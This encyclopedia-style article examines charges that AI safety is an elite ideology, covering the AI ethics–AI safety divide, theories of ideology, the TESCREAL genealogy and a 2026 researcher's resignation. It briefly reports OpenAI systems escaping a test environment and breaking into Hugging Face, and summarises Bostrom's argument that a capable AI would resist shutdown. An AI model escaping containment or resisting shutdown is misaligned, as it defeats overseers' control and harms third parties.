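# Critiques of AI safety as elite ideology, and the field's replies

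## AI safety, AI ethics and the charge of ideology

AI safety and AI ethics are two research communities that study the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI safety researchers concentrate on catastrophes that advanced systems might cause, including human extinction, while AI ethics researchers concentrate on systems already in use, and on fairness, accountability and the treatment of workers. Relations between the two are often poor. Critics, many of them from AI ethics and the neighbouring social sciences, have repeatedly called the fear of extinction an elite ideology, meaning a set of beliefs that spreads or survives because it serves a privileged group, whether or not the believers realise this. AI safety researchers mostly answer that the danger is real, regardless of who first raised it. The accusation combines two questions, whether a belief serves the powerful and whether it is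 true, and people in the dispute often answer one when their opponents have asked the other.

### The two communities

AI ethics took shape in the mid-2010s. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, traces it to work on fairness and bias in universities and technology companies, and credits much of its early energy to findings of racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing software. Its researchers also draw on critical theory and on science and technology studies, the social study of how scientists and engineers work. Their main venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. They work in universities, company ethics teams and small independent bodies such as the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, one of the field's leading figures, runs the latter. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit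 Gebru*, that AI research had become "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that its money should come from somewhere other than companies and the military. Some of the field's products are now routine, such as the model card, a short document in which developers state what a model is for and how well it performs.

AI safety has older and odder roots. Around 1995 a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky joined the Extropians, a mailing list of techno-optimists whose other members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the "singularity", the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, as fast as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to make such a machine benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. His blog grew into the web forum LessWrong, where people discussed superhuman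 AI seriously when few academics would. Critics who stress this ancestry use the acronym TESCREAL, which Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined for seven linked movements from transhumanism to longtermism.

For years the field's researchers published there and on similar forums more than in journals. Today they also publish at machine-learning conferences, and they work at AI companies, non-profits and government institutes. Much of the field's early money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen, who discloses working for an employer that the foundation also funds, puts the foundation's spending on AI risk since 2016 at more than $530 million.

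These two portraits are partly caricatures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the stereotypes in order to challenge them, starting with the names. Using "safety" only for extinction risk suggests that a biased policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it misidentifies, while limiting "ethics" to bias and fairness overlooks that concern for future generations is also an ethical position. Many researchers fit neither camp, and the camps support many of the same regulations. The names have still persisted through what sociologists call boundary work, researchers' efforts to define their field and decide who may speak for it.

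AI safety and AI ethics still differ in two ways after the debunking. The first difference is factual. People in AI safety generally think that developers will eventually be able to build autonomous agents nobody can control, while people in AI ethics give this a negligible chance in the foreseeable future. The second is moral. People in AI safety lean utilitarian and count the interests of the greatest number, including people not yet born, while people in AI ethics give priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Bristow and colleagues suspect that the factual difference explains most of the others, including the readiness of each side to doubt the other's good faith. A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary will look for some other reason why people spend their careers on it.

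### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

Bostrom introduced his definition of existential risk in a 2002 paper and refined it in 2013. It covers the extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth and any event that permanently and drastically destroys that life's potential for desirable development. This is wider than the ordinary meaning of an existential risk from AI, which is a risk that AI kills everyone. Bostrom ties "potential" to technological maturity, a state in which a civilisation has come close to the greatest productivity and control over nature that physics allows. His 2013 paper lists four kinds of existential catastrophe, and humanity dies out before reaching that state in only one of them. In another, permanent stagnation, people survive but never reach it. A peaceful farming civilisation that lasted a million years could therefore count as a catastrophe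 on Bostrom's account if it had permanently lost the ability to become anything else.

Critics dispute this second half of the definition because somebody has to decide which futures count as fulfilling humanity's potential, and Bostrom's answer gives advanced technology a central place. The first half is much less contentious. When a critic and a safety researcher argue about whether existential risk is a parochial idea, they may be thinking of different halves.

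Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, using evidence and reasoning. It began among philosophers in Oxford and at first directed donations to people in extreme poverty, which is still a large part of its work. During the 2010s, some of its leading thinkers adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. By about 2019, according to Justen, they regarded runaway AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the movement, estimated in his book *The Precipice* that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years was roughly one in ten.

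Simple arithmetic explains both the appeal of longtermism and the suspicion it arouses. Bostrom, in the 2013 paper, supposes that the Earth could support 10<sup>16</sup> future human lives, a figure he regards as conservative. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>, would then produce an expected gain of 10<sup>8</sup>, or a hundred million, lives from a change in probability too small for anyone to measure. Philosophers contest all three assumptions needed to accept this conclusion: that future people matter as much as living ones, that present actions can shift such odds in a known direction, and that expected value remains a good guide when probabilities are this tiny.

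People can worry about extinction without accepting longtermism. If the chance of extinction within a decade were one in ten, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive would be 800 million. An objection to longtermism therefore applies to only some of the reasons people have for working on AI safety. How many of those reasons depend on longtermism is an empirical question.

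### From *Superintelligence* to the Coxon affair

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers in 2014. Its central claim is that intelligence and good aims are independent, so a machine could become extremely capable while pursuing a goal its makers never intended. Such a machine would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both would help it achieve almost any goal.

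In December 2020 Gebru, then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the costs and biases of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. According to Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Google fired her for writing it; Google's managers said at the time that they had accepted her resignation. Many in AI ethics took the episode as proof that companies tolerate little criticism from their own staff.

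Effective altruism was badly hurt in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. A jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. He had been among the movement's largest donors, and his foundation had made reducing risks from AI one of its aims. Later the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI risk became a subject for newspapers. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the May letter, which led critics to ask why companies would advertise that their product might kill everyone.

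That question returned on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that some people who build AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and that the warning was no "marketing stunt". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* (2026) reported his view that AI is safe to use now but could become a threat as it grows more powerful.

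Colleagues backed Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent, but judged the risk from present models to be low. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

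Coxon's career quickly came into dispute. He had split three years between OpenAI and Anthropic, joining Anthropic only in 2026, though the Fortune headline gives the impression that he spent all three there. A columnist at The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, described him as an entry-level employee and a political operative, and called the affair an "op" to bring about regulation that would cripple Anthropic's rivals. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, called the first description absurd, since Coxon had worked on a technical team at OpenAI for more than two years, and found no real evidence that he was a Democratic operative. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks the extinction forecast is fantasy, so he had no stake in defending Coxon. He also argued that Coxon is a much better witness to what people inside the two companies think than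 to whether they are right.

The dispute crossed political lines. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour made a socialist version of The Daily Wire's charge, that talk of extinction advertises the product and distracts from the damage AI already does. Futrelle took the opposite position in The Nation, also a left-wing magazine, in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), whose summary included the advice to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that companies were marketing unreliable systems as superintelligent so that they could police themselves. Gebru called the result regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. McQue's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide for radio listeners, described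 the debate in terms of factions rather than two sides.

### What it means to call a belief an ideology

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberals have used "ideology" to mean unacknowledged partisanship, and conservatives have used it to mean schemes to remake society from abstract principles. Marxists developed the sense most relevant here, in which an ideology helps keep an unjust order in place by hiding how that order works.

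In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), the philosopher Raymond Geuss distinguished three kinds of fault that critics in this tradition might find in a belief. The fault is epistemic if the belief is false or its holders lack good grounds for it. Geuss's examples include presenting one group's interest as everybody's and treating a social arrangement as a fact of nature. The fault is functional if the belief does harm by supporting domination, whatever its other merits. The fault is genetic, meaning related to origins, if people hold the belief because of their social position or because of motives they could not comfortably admit to themselves.

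Epistemic, functional and genetic objections all appeared within days of Coxon's resignation, and each could hold even if the other two failed. Seymour's epistemic objection is that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does, so stories about its hidden purposes mistake a figure of speech for a cause. His functional objection is that fear of the machine brings in investment. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, but a functional objection works just as well against sincere people. *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), a profile by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, provides material for a genetic objection. It reports that Coxon is the son of a professor and came across *Superintelligence* as a schoolboy, at what it calls an elite school in Oxford. A critic could say that he learned to expect the catastrophe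 long before he had seen any evidence for it.

Theorists disagree about how the three kinds of criticism fit together. Buchanan and Levinson (2025), in *Theories of Ideology*, note that some critical theorists rely on one kind and some on all of them. Tommie Shelby, a philosopher who developed his account in "Ideology, Racism, and Critical Social Theory" (2003), sets a more demanding standard. In a later version, which the philosopher Sally Haslanger quotes, an ideology is a set of beliefs, common in a society, that give a misleading picture of how that society works and that create or prolong injustice "through this distortion". A critic therefore has to show both that the beliefs mislead people and that they support injustice by doing so. Shelby's account also allows for criticism of an ideology's origins. As the philosopher César Cabezas explains, people may adopt an ideology to protect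 a flattering picture of themselves or a dominant position, and they need not be aware that they are doing so.

On Shelby's account, harmful effects are not enough to make a belief ideological, so critics of AI safety must also discuss whether AI is dangerous. If harmful effects were enough, the critics would only need to show who gains from the fear. If the risk is about as large as Hubinger thinks, then on Shelby's account belief in it is not ideology, however many companies make money from it, though a critic could still object to how those companies use the belief.

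### When the origin of a belief counts against it

The history of malaria shows that a belief can serve the powerful and still be true. In 1897 Ronald Ross, a British doctor in the Indian Medical Service, found the malaria parasite in the stomach of a mosquito, and the next year he showed that mosquitoes pass the disease between birds. Malaria had been killing European officials and traders in West Africa, and Britain's colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, promoted tropical medicine to keep them alive. In Freetown, Sierra Leone, the administration used the new theory to justify a hilltop suburb for Europeans only, arguing that African neighbours carried the parasite. The theory came out of a colonial institution, served colonial power and helped to excuse segregation, but it was correct. The housing policy was unjust and did not follow from the biology, and knowing how malaria spreads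 has since saved millions of African lives.

Rejecting Ross's finding because of who paid him would have been an example of the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim false merely because of where it came from. But a claim's origin does matter when the claim rests on someone's word or judgement and the origin shows how far to trust it. The test is whether people would have come to believe the claim even if it were false.

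Suppose, to use invented numbers, that other evidence gives a danger a 20 percent chance of being real, and that a group of experts then raises the alarm. If such experts raise it 90 percent of the time when a danger is real and 10 percent of the time when it is not, the probability rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69 percent. Now suppose we learn that their training and salaries would have led them to raise it 90 percent of the time in either case. Their alarm then carries no information, and the probability returns to 20 percent, not to zero, because discrediting the experts leaves the other evidence unchanged. To push the probability below 20 percent, a critic would have to show that these experts are more likely to raise the alarm when the danger is not real.

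People who distrusted Ronald Ross could still check his claim that mosquitoes transmit malaria, by dissecting mosquitoes themselves. No one can check a prediction of extinction by AI that way before it happens. Outsiders can check some of the evidence, such as tests of what present systems can do and reports of what they have done. But getting from that evidence to a forecast like "greater than 10 percent in the next decade" depends heavily on the judgement of a fairly small group of people, many of whom know one another and read the same books. Genetic criticism, which questions a belief because of its origins, is therefore stronger against the forecast than against the test results, and it weakens as the checkable evidence grows.

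Even then, a view that originates among privileged people may be right. Buchanan and Levinson discuss the first British abolitionists, who saw that slavery was wrong when most of their society did not. In Buchanan's account, "moral pioneers" tend to be comfortably placed because such people can withstand losing friends and business over an unpopular view, and others listen to them. Privilege can therefore free people to say what their neighbours would punish, though it can also blind them to harms that fall on others. A critic has to show which has happened in the case at hand.

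Critics of ideology live in the same society as the people they criticise, and Buchanan and Levinson ask how such critics can know that their own judgement is free of the distortion they find in others. AI ethics researchers also have careers, funders and a stake in which harms the public takes seriously. Gebru, for example, lost her post at Google in a dispute over the dangers of language models and has since founded an institute meant to be independent of companies like Google. This history is a reason to check her claims about the industry, but not to think them false.

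## The AI ethics critique: extinction talk neglects people already harmed

Many AI ethics researchers object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Gebru made this objection in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, an essay Wired published in November 2022, weeks after FTX collapsed. She argued that a privileged few had imagined the machine apocalypse, that billionaires who feared it were paying for research to prevent it, and that their money had also helped build the large language models whose harms she studied.

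The following March, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which appears in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The institute asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and build nonhuman minds that might replace us. It cited, among other research, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Gebru had left Google. A stochastic parrot is a program that strings words together by probability without grasping their meaning.

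Gebru and three co-authors, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, rejected the open letter in a reply on 31 March, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real media, and had proposed some of them in their own paper. Their main complaint, quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, was that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these useful parts. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions, according to DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

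### The argument in steps

Different critics stress different parts of the case. Put together, it runs:

1. AI systems already harm identifiable people, most of whom have little power.
2. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are finite, so extinction gets its share partly at those people's expense.
3. The scenarios in which AI causes extinction are speculative.
4. These scenarios appeal most to people whom the present harms do not reach.
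5. So extinction owes its prominence to the privilege of those who worry about it.

The four premises are factual, although calling a danger "speculative" also involves a judgement about how much evidence it needs before it deserves public money. The conclusion is factual too, since it explains how a subject became prominent. To argue for what a government should do, the critics also need the moral premise that known harm to people with little power has a stronger claim on us than an uncertain danger to everyone. They seldom state this premise separately. A person could accept all four factual premises and still put extinction first, by arguing that even a small chance of killing everyone is a large expected loss.

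Müller and Spielkamp defend the moral premise most fully in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch published in September 2025. They object to weighing expected losses in this way because such calculations can include trillions of future lives but leave out whatever is hard to count, such as dignity and justice. They prefer an ethics of rights, in which benefits to others cannot justify violating one person's basic rights. Such an ethics can still take extinction into account, since extinction would violate everyone's rights at once. But it forbids a government to neglect people's rights now in exchange for a tiny reduction in the odds of a distant catastrophe.

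### Present harms and finite attention

Few people on either side deny that AI systems harm people now. In Scientific American, Bender, a linguist, and the sociologist Alex Hanna cite wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through management software. They add that hate speech and misinformation spread in languages other than English. Most of these harms fall on people who cannot easily sue or move away.

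The claim that extinction takes attention from such people is more contentious. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the most careful case for it in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They were responding to a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called for making the reduction of extinction risk "a global priority". More than 350 people signed it (Goudarzi 2023). Richards and colleagues take the word "priority" literally, arguing that governments pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people copy one another in deciding what to notice. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger on which societies spend little because climate change is more pressing.

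Their second worry is that fear of extinction may produce the wrong rules. A government trying to prevent an uncontrollable AI might restrict the public release of models and training data. This would make it harder for outsiders to inspect AI systems and for small firms to compete with large ones. Likewise, researchers who must fill in questionnaires about existential risk may spend less time asking whether their results are reproducible or whether their models amplify social bias.

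Richards and colleagues also claim that giving priority to existential risk may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". If attention is finite, an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on rogue AI, so the claim holds only if work on present harms also reduces the distant danger. They think it does, and suggest that defences against today's AI-assisted scams would help against a manipulative superintelligence. But they concede that some research on existential risk brings immediate benefits too, such as ways to detect manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended. Each kind of work can therefore help the other, and it remains to be shown which helps more.

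Extinction talk could also do harm without distracting anyone from present harms. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic suggests that overstating what AI can do encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and that people who do not know the technology are more likely to accept its errors. Stories of superintelligence might add to this overconfidence, although a frightening story could just as easily make a hospital more cautious.

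In September 2026 the argument turned to motive and timing. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had just joined calls to slow AI development, citing a danger to humanity. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) declined to guess whether they meant it. Either way, she wrote, talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and schools were banning AI from classrooms. But the timing is weak evidence, because Coxon's resignation had put extinction on the front pages only days earlier, and executives would have had to respond when reporters asked about it.

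Müller and Spielkamp point to the hundreds of millions of dollars that Open Philanthropy has spent on AI safety. That spending does not show where the money would otherwise have gone. A foundation worried about extinction might have spent it on preventing pandemics rather than on fighting wage theft. The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms is causal, and researchers have tested it in experiments.

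### How speculative is extinction?

Although the critics share a vocabulary, they disagree about how seriously to take the risk of extinction. Gebru says that "magical machine gods don't exist". Bender told Congress that people can end up worrying about "fantasy scenarios" when they overlook how much meaning they themselves supply in reading a program's output. Marcus, who comes from outside AI ethics, accepts that AI poses many real risks but thinks that constant attention to the end of the world has made matters worse. Richards and colleagues call extinction "extremely unlikely" but possible, and want some research on it to continue. Müller and Spielkamp say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, but they reject the way longtermists and AI companies frame those risks.

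Richards and colleagues base their estimate on how past extinctions happened. One species has wiped out another by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the environment, and superior intelligence was not the deciding factor. The spread of plants in the Late Devonian, for example, probably helped to kill off many animals, even though the animals were more intelligent. AI cannot at present do any of these things on its own. People supply its electricity and chips, it has no body to hunt with, and people decide how many data centres to build. An AI that could do without humans would need automated mines, power stations, factories and shipping. People could see the danger and intervene at each step towards such an economy.

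The essay dates from the months after GPT-4 appeared, and its description of AI as easily fooled has held up less well than its argument about checkpoints, which depends on the physical economy. That argument is weakest on manipulation, because a very capable system might persuade people to build what it needs, and a checkpoint is useless if the people guarding it have been deceived. Richards and colleagues reply that we should train people and develop software to resist the manipulation we already see. They assume that such defences would still work against a far more capable system.

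They also compare the case for priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs every earthly concern. If a catastrophe would do infinite harm, its expected harm is infinite at any probability above zero, and so outweighs every ordinary problem. They add that most AI researchers do not want governments to halt the research or to control it like nuclear weapons, so those researchers cannot really accept the wager. This second point was stronger in 2023 than after the executives' appeals of September 2026. The comparison with Pascal also does not apply to people who, like Hubinger, think the probability is high, because they can be alarmed without assuming infinite harm.

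AlgorithmWatch's objection is to the way people reason about the danger. Müller and Spielkamp find three faults:

- Technological determinism: forecasters first suppose that superintelligence will come, then treat its arrival as a fixed fact to which policy must adapt. Whether to build it ought to be one of the things policy decides.
- False precision: the probabilities come from asking experts for their opinions about something that has never happened, yet they enter the sums as if someone had measured them like the odds of a coin toss.
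- An illusion of neutrality: almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so giving it priority looks impartial, although it favours one moral theory over others.

The charge of determinism fits some company executives, such as Altman, who said in 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build human-level AI. It fits the pause letter badly, because the signatories wanted society to decide whether to build such systems. They wrote that the decision "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a view similar to AlgorithmWatch's.

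The objection to expert probabilities has force, but it also applies to Müller and Spielkamp's own argument. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, that weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and that the world might then be unable to deal with existential threats. They call this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, which is also a judgement about something nobody has observed, though they give no number. To their credit, they say that research would have to establish whether longtermists really neglect such routes.

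Critics who, like Gebru, think the fear of extinction has no basis can make the charge of privilege more easily than critics who take long-term risks seriously. The second group has to show that the fear has spread further than the evidence warrants.

### Who can afford to worry about extinction

Mitchell, who once oversaw ethical AI research at Google, criticised the pause letter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She said the letter asserted priorities that benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that ignoring harms happening now "is a privilege that some of us don't have". The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which, according to PC Gamer, gave it about €3.5 million.

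Gebru attributed the fear itself to privilege when she spoke to Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*. She said billionaires think about bunkers and the end of the world because they are "so privileged they can't think of anything else in the world attacking them". Mitchell's remark could be true even if AI does threaten everyone, since a person can be right about a future danger and indifferent to a present injustice. Gebru's explanation makes a stronger claim, because it requires that billionaires would have come to fear AI whether or not it was dangerous.

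Gebru's evidence includes a 2015 conversation in which she asked Musk why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. By that standard, a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people in poor countries ranks below one that also kills the rich. Gebru understandably found the answer telling, but someone with no thought for his own safety might rank the two in the same order, because the second disaster kills more people. Musk is also only one man, and it would take surveys to show whether fear of extinction is concentrated among the privileged.

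Sceptics of extinction risk can be privileged too. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the Noema essay with three others, is a vice president at Google, which might benefit from the view that its products will not cause human extinction.

### Who answers for a rogue machine

Critics also object that stories about rogue machines may draw blame away from the companies that built the machines, tested them badly and put them on sale. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers wrote in 2023 that the harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". On this view, "the AI did it" is a poor description of a wrongful arrest, because a firm sold the software and a police force chose to rely on it.

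On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, Gebru accused the companies of regulatory capture in an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, and said they wanted to avoid being held "liable through existing laws". A company that claims to be guarding humanity against an unprecedented force can ask for special rules instead of facing the lawsuits that the manufacturer of a faulty product can expect.

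In *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations*, the computer scientist Ringer (2026) accused AI companies of trying to "launder responsibility to the tools they build". Ringer took an example from that summer, when OpenAI's systems escaped from a confined test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. Ringer's point is that a company had built those systems and was testing them at the time. Another example came from mathematics, where twenty-seven winners of the Fields Medal, the subject's most prestigious prize, signed a declaration entitled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". "Misalignment" usually means that a machine has the wrong aims, but the mathematicians were accusing companies of rushing out results to advertise their products.

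Unlike the charge of privilege, the argument about responsibility does not depend on extinction being unlikely. It also allows that a machine can act in ways its makers never intended. Common-law courts have long held the keeper of a tiger liable for an attack the keeper did not plan. Similarly, a safety researcher can believe that an AI system might pursue aims of its own and still want its maker to pay for the damage.

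The remaining claim is that people who hear about rogue machines blame companies less. Neither Gebru nor Ringer offers measurements of this, and the Hugging Face case is evidence against it. In November 2026, after months of talk about rogue agents, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards").

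## The TESCREAL argument about the origins of AI safety

Gebru and Torres trace both the ambition to build superhuman AI and the fear of it to eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They made the case in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a paper published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. The paper attributes the fear to the history of an intellectual movement, rather than to the comfort of a few rich men, as Gebru's remark about billionaires and bunkers did. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, reports having belonged to that movement from 2009 to 2019, and cites a survey in which they ranked sixth among the most prolific writers on existential risk.

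### Seven movements

The paper examines which ideologies drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for a machine that can match people at most intellectual work. Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, lists three kinds of evidence: the writings of the movement's leading figures, journalists' reports on projects and their funders, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The table lists the movements in the order of the acronym, which is roughly the order in which they appeared. Its details come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper.

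| Movement | Beginnings | Central idea | Leading figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Julian Huxley's essay of 1957; an organised movement from the late 1980s | People should use technology to become "posthuman", as different from us as we are from our distant ancestors | Julian Huxley, Max More, Nick Bostrom |
| Extropianism | Extropy Institute, 1988 | Intelligence and order can grow without limit, with the help of free markets | Max More, Tom Morrow |
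| Singularitarianism | The word dates from 1991 | Self-improving AI will soon surpass people and break history in two | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Cosmism | *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 | Posthuman minds should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | LessWrong, 2009 | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander |
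| Effective altruism | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | William MacAskill, Toby Ord |
| Longtermism | Oxford, late 2010s | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Hilary Greaves |

### The case for a single bundle

Gebru and Torres begin by arguing that transhumanism descends from eugenics. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for a programme of encouraging the "fit" to have children and preventing the "unfit" from doing so. California sterilised people against their will from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the state's programme as a model. The link to transhumanism is the biologist Julian Huxley, who argued in a 1957 essay that humanity could "transcend itself" and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism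 a second wave of eugenics. In their account, it took shape around 1990, when genetic engineering promised to change people within a single generation and left the decision to individuals instead of the state.

Thirty years separate Huxley's essay from the Extropy Institute, the first organised group of modern transhumanists, so this link rests mainly on a shared word and aim. The later links are firmer because the people involved worked together. An Extropian coined the word "singularitarian". Yudkowsky went from the Extropian mailing list to found the Singularity Institute, where he hired the cosmist Goertzel, and later founded LessWrong. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Ord wrote a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom before effective altruism existed. Torres (2026) gives several of these details in *Skeptical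 of the TESCREAL Acronym?* and explains that effective altruism is in the acronym mainly because longtermism developed inside it. Torres's later encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, adds a second root, the Russian Cosmism of the nineteenth century.

The paper also traces funding links. The investor Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute more than $1.6 million. The founders of DeepMind approached him after the institute's 2010 summit and secured an early investment. In 2015 Musk, Thiel, Altman and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy later added $30 million. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Bankman-Fried's companies. This funding is the paper's best evidence, since it shows that people from a small circle helped start three of the leading AI companies. Some other links are weak. Globaia lists a $5.16 million grant from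 Open Philanthropy under Musk's company xAI, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI.

Gebru and Torres then argue that the movements inherited the prejudices of the first eugenicists along with their interest in intelligence. Their evidence includes:

- messages of 1996 in which prominent Extropians ranked races by intelligence (Bostrom apologised in January 2023 for one he had written);
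- Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, whose list of dangers includes "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children than others;
- approving references to Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a book on IQ that critics regard as scientific racism;
- a score that the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people's usefulness, which deducted points for an IQ of 100 and, according to Globaia, gave the highest values to people working on AI.

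Some of this evidence is weaker in context. Bostrom's 2002 paper also says that IQ scores have been rising and that evolution works too slowly for the problem to matter. The rest shows that influential members held or tolerated ugly ideas. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the TESCREAL paper from Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that racism, classism and ableism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI", but quotations from leaders cannot show how widespread those attitudes are.

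The last shared feature is a vision of the future in which AGI brings either paradise or doom. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote of "paradise engineering throughout the universe". Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of a superintelligence with the wrong aims, but still argued for building one with the right aims.

Gebru and Torres conclude that these ideologies drive the AGI race, although many people who work on AGI do not hold them and some have never heard of them. They also conclude that nobody can build AGI safely, because engineers test a product against the job it has to do, and a system meant to do every job cannot be tested that way. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers and solve mathematical problems. Users got authoritative-sounding nonsense from it, and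 Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with a narrow, defined purpose instead. Their safety argument does not depend on tracing the ideologies back to Galton, so a reader could accept it while rejecting the genealogy.

### Why doomers and accelerationists share a label

The TESCREAL argument puts people who warn that AI will kill everyone in the same movement as accelerationists, who want companies to build it faster and say that people die because of delay. Bostrom's definition of existential risk explains much of this seemingly odd grouping. He counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe, so anyone who accepts his definition has reason both to want superhuman AI eventually and to fear building it badly.

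In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, Torres agrees that everyone should care about extinction in the ordinary sense. But Bostrom's sense of the word depends on a future in which as many as 10<sup>58</sup> digital people live in computer simulations across the universe, and Torres doubts that most of us would mourn the loss of that future. The difference affects what people will risk. When someone asked Yudkowsky how many deaths would be acceptable to prevent AGI, he answered that enough people should survive to form a viable breeding population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

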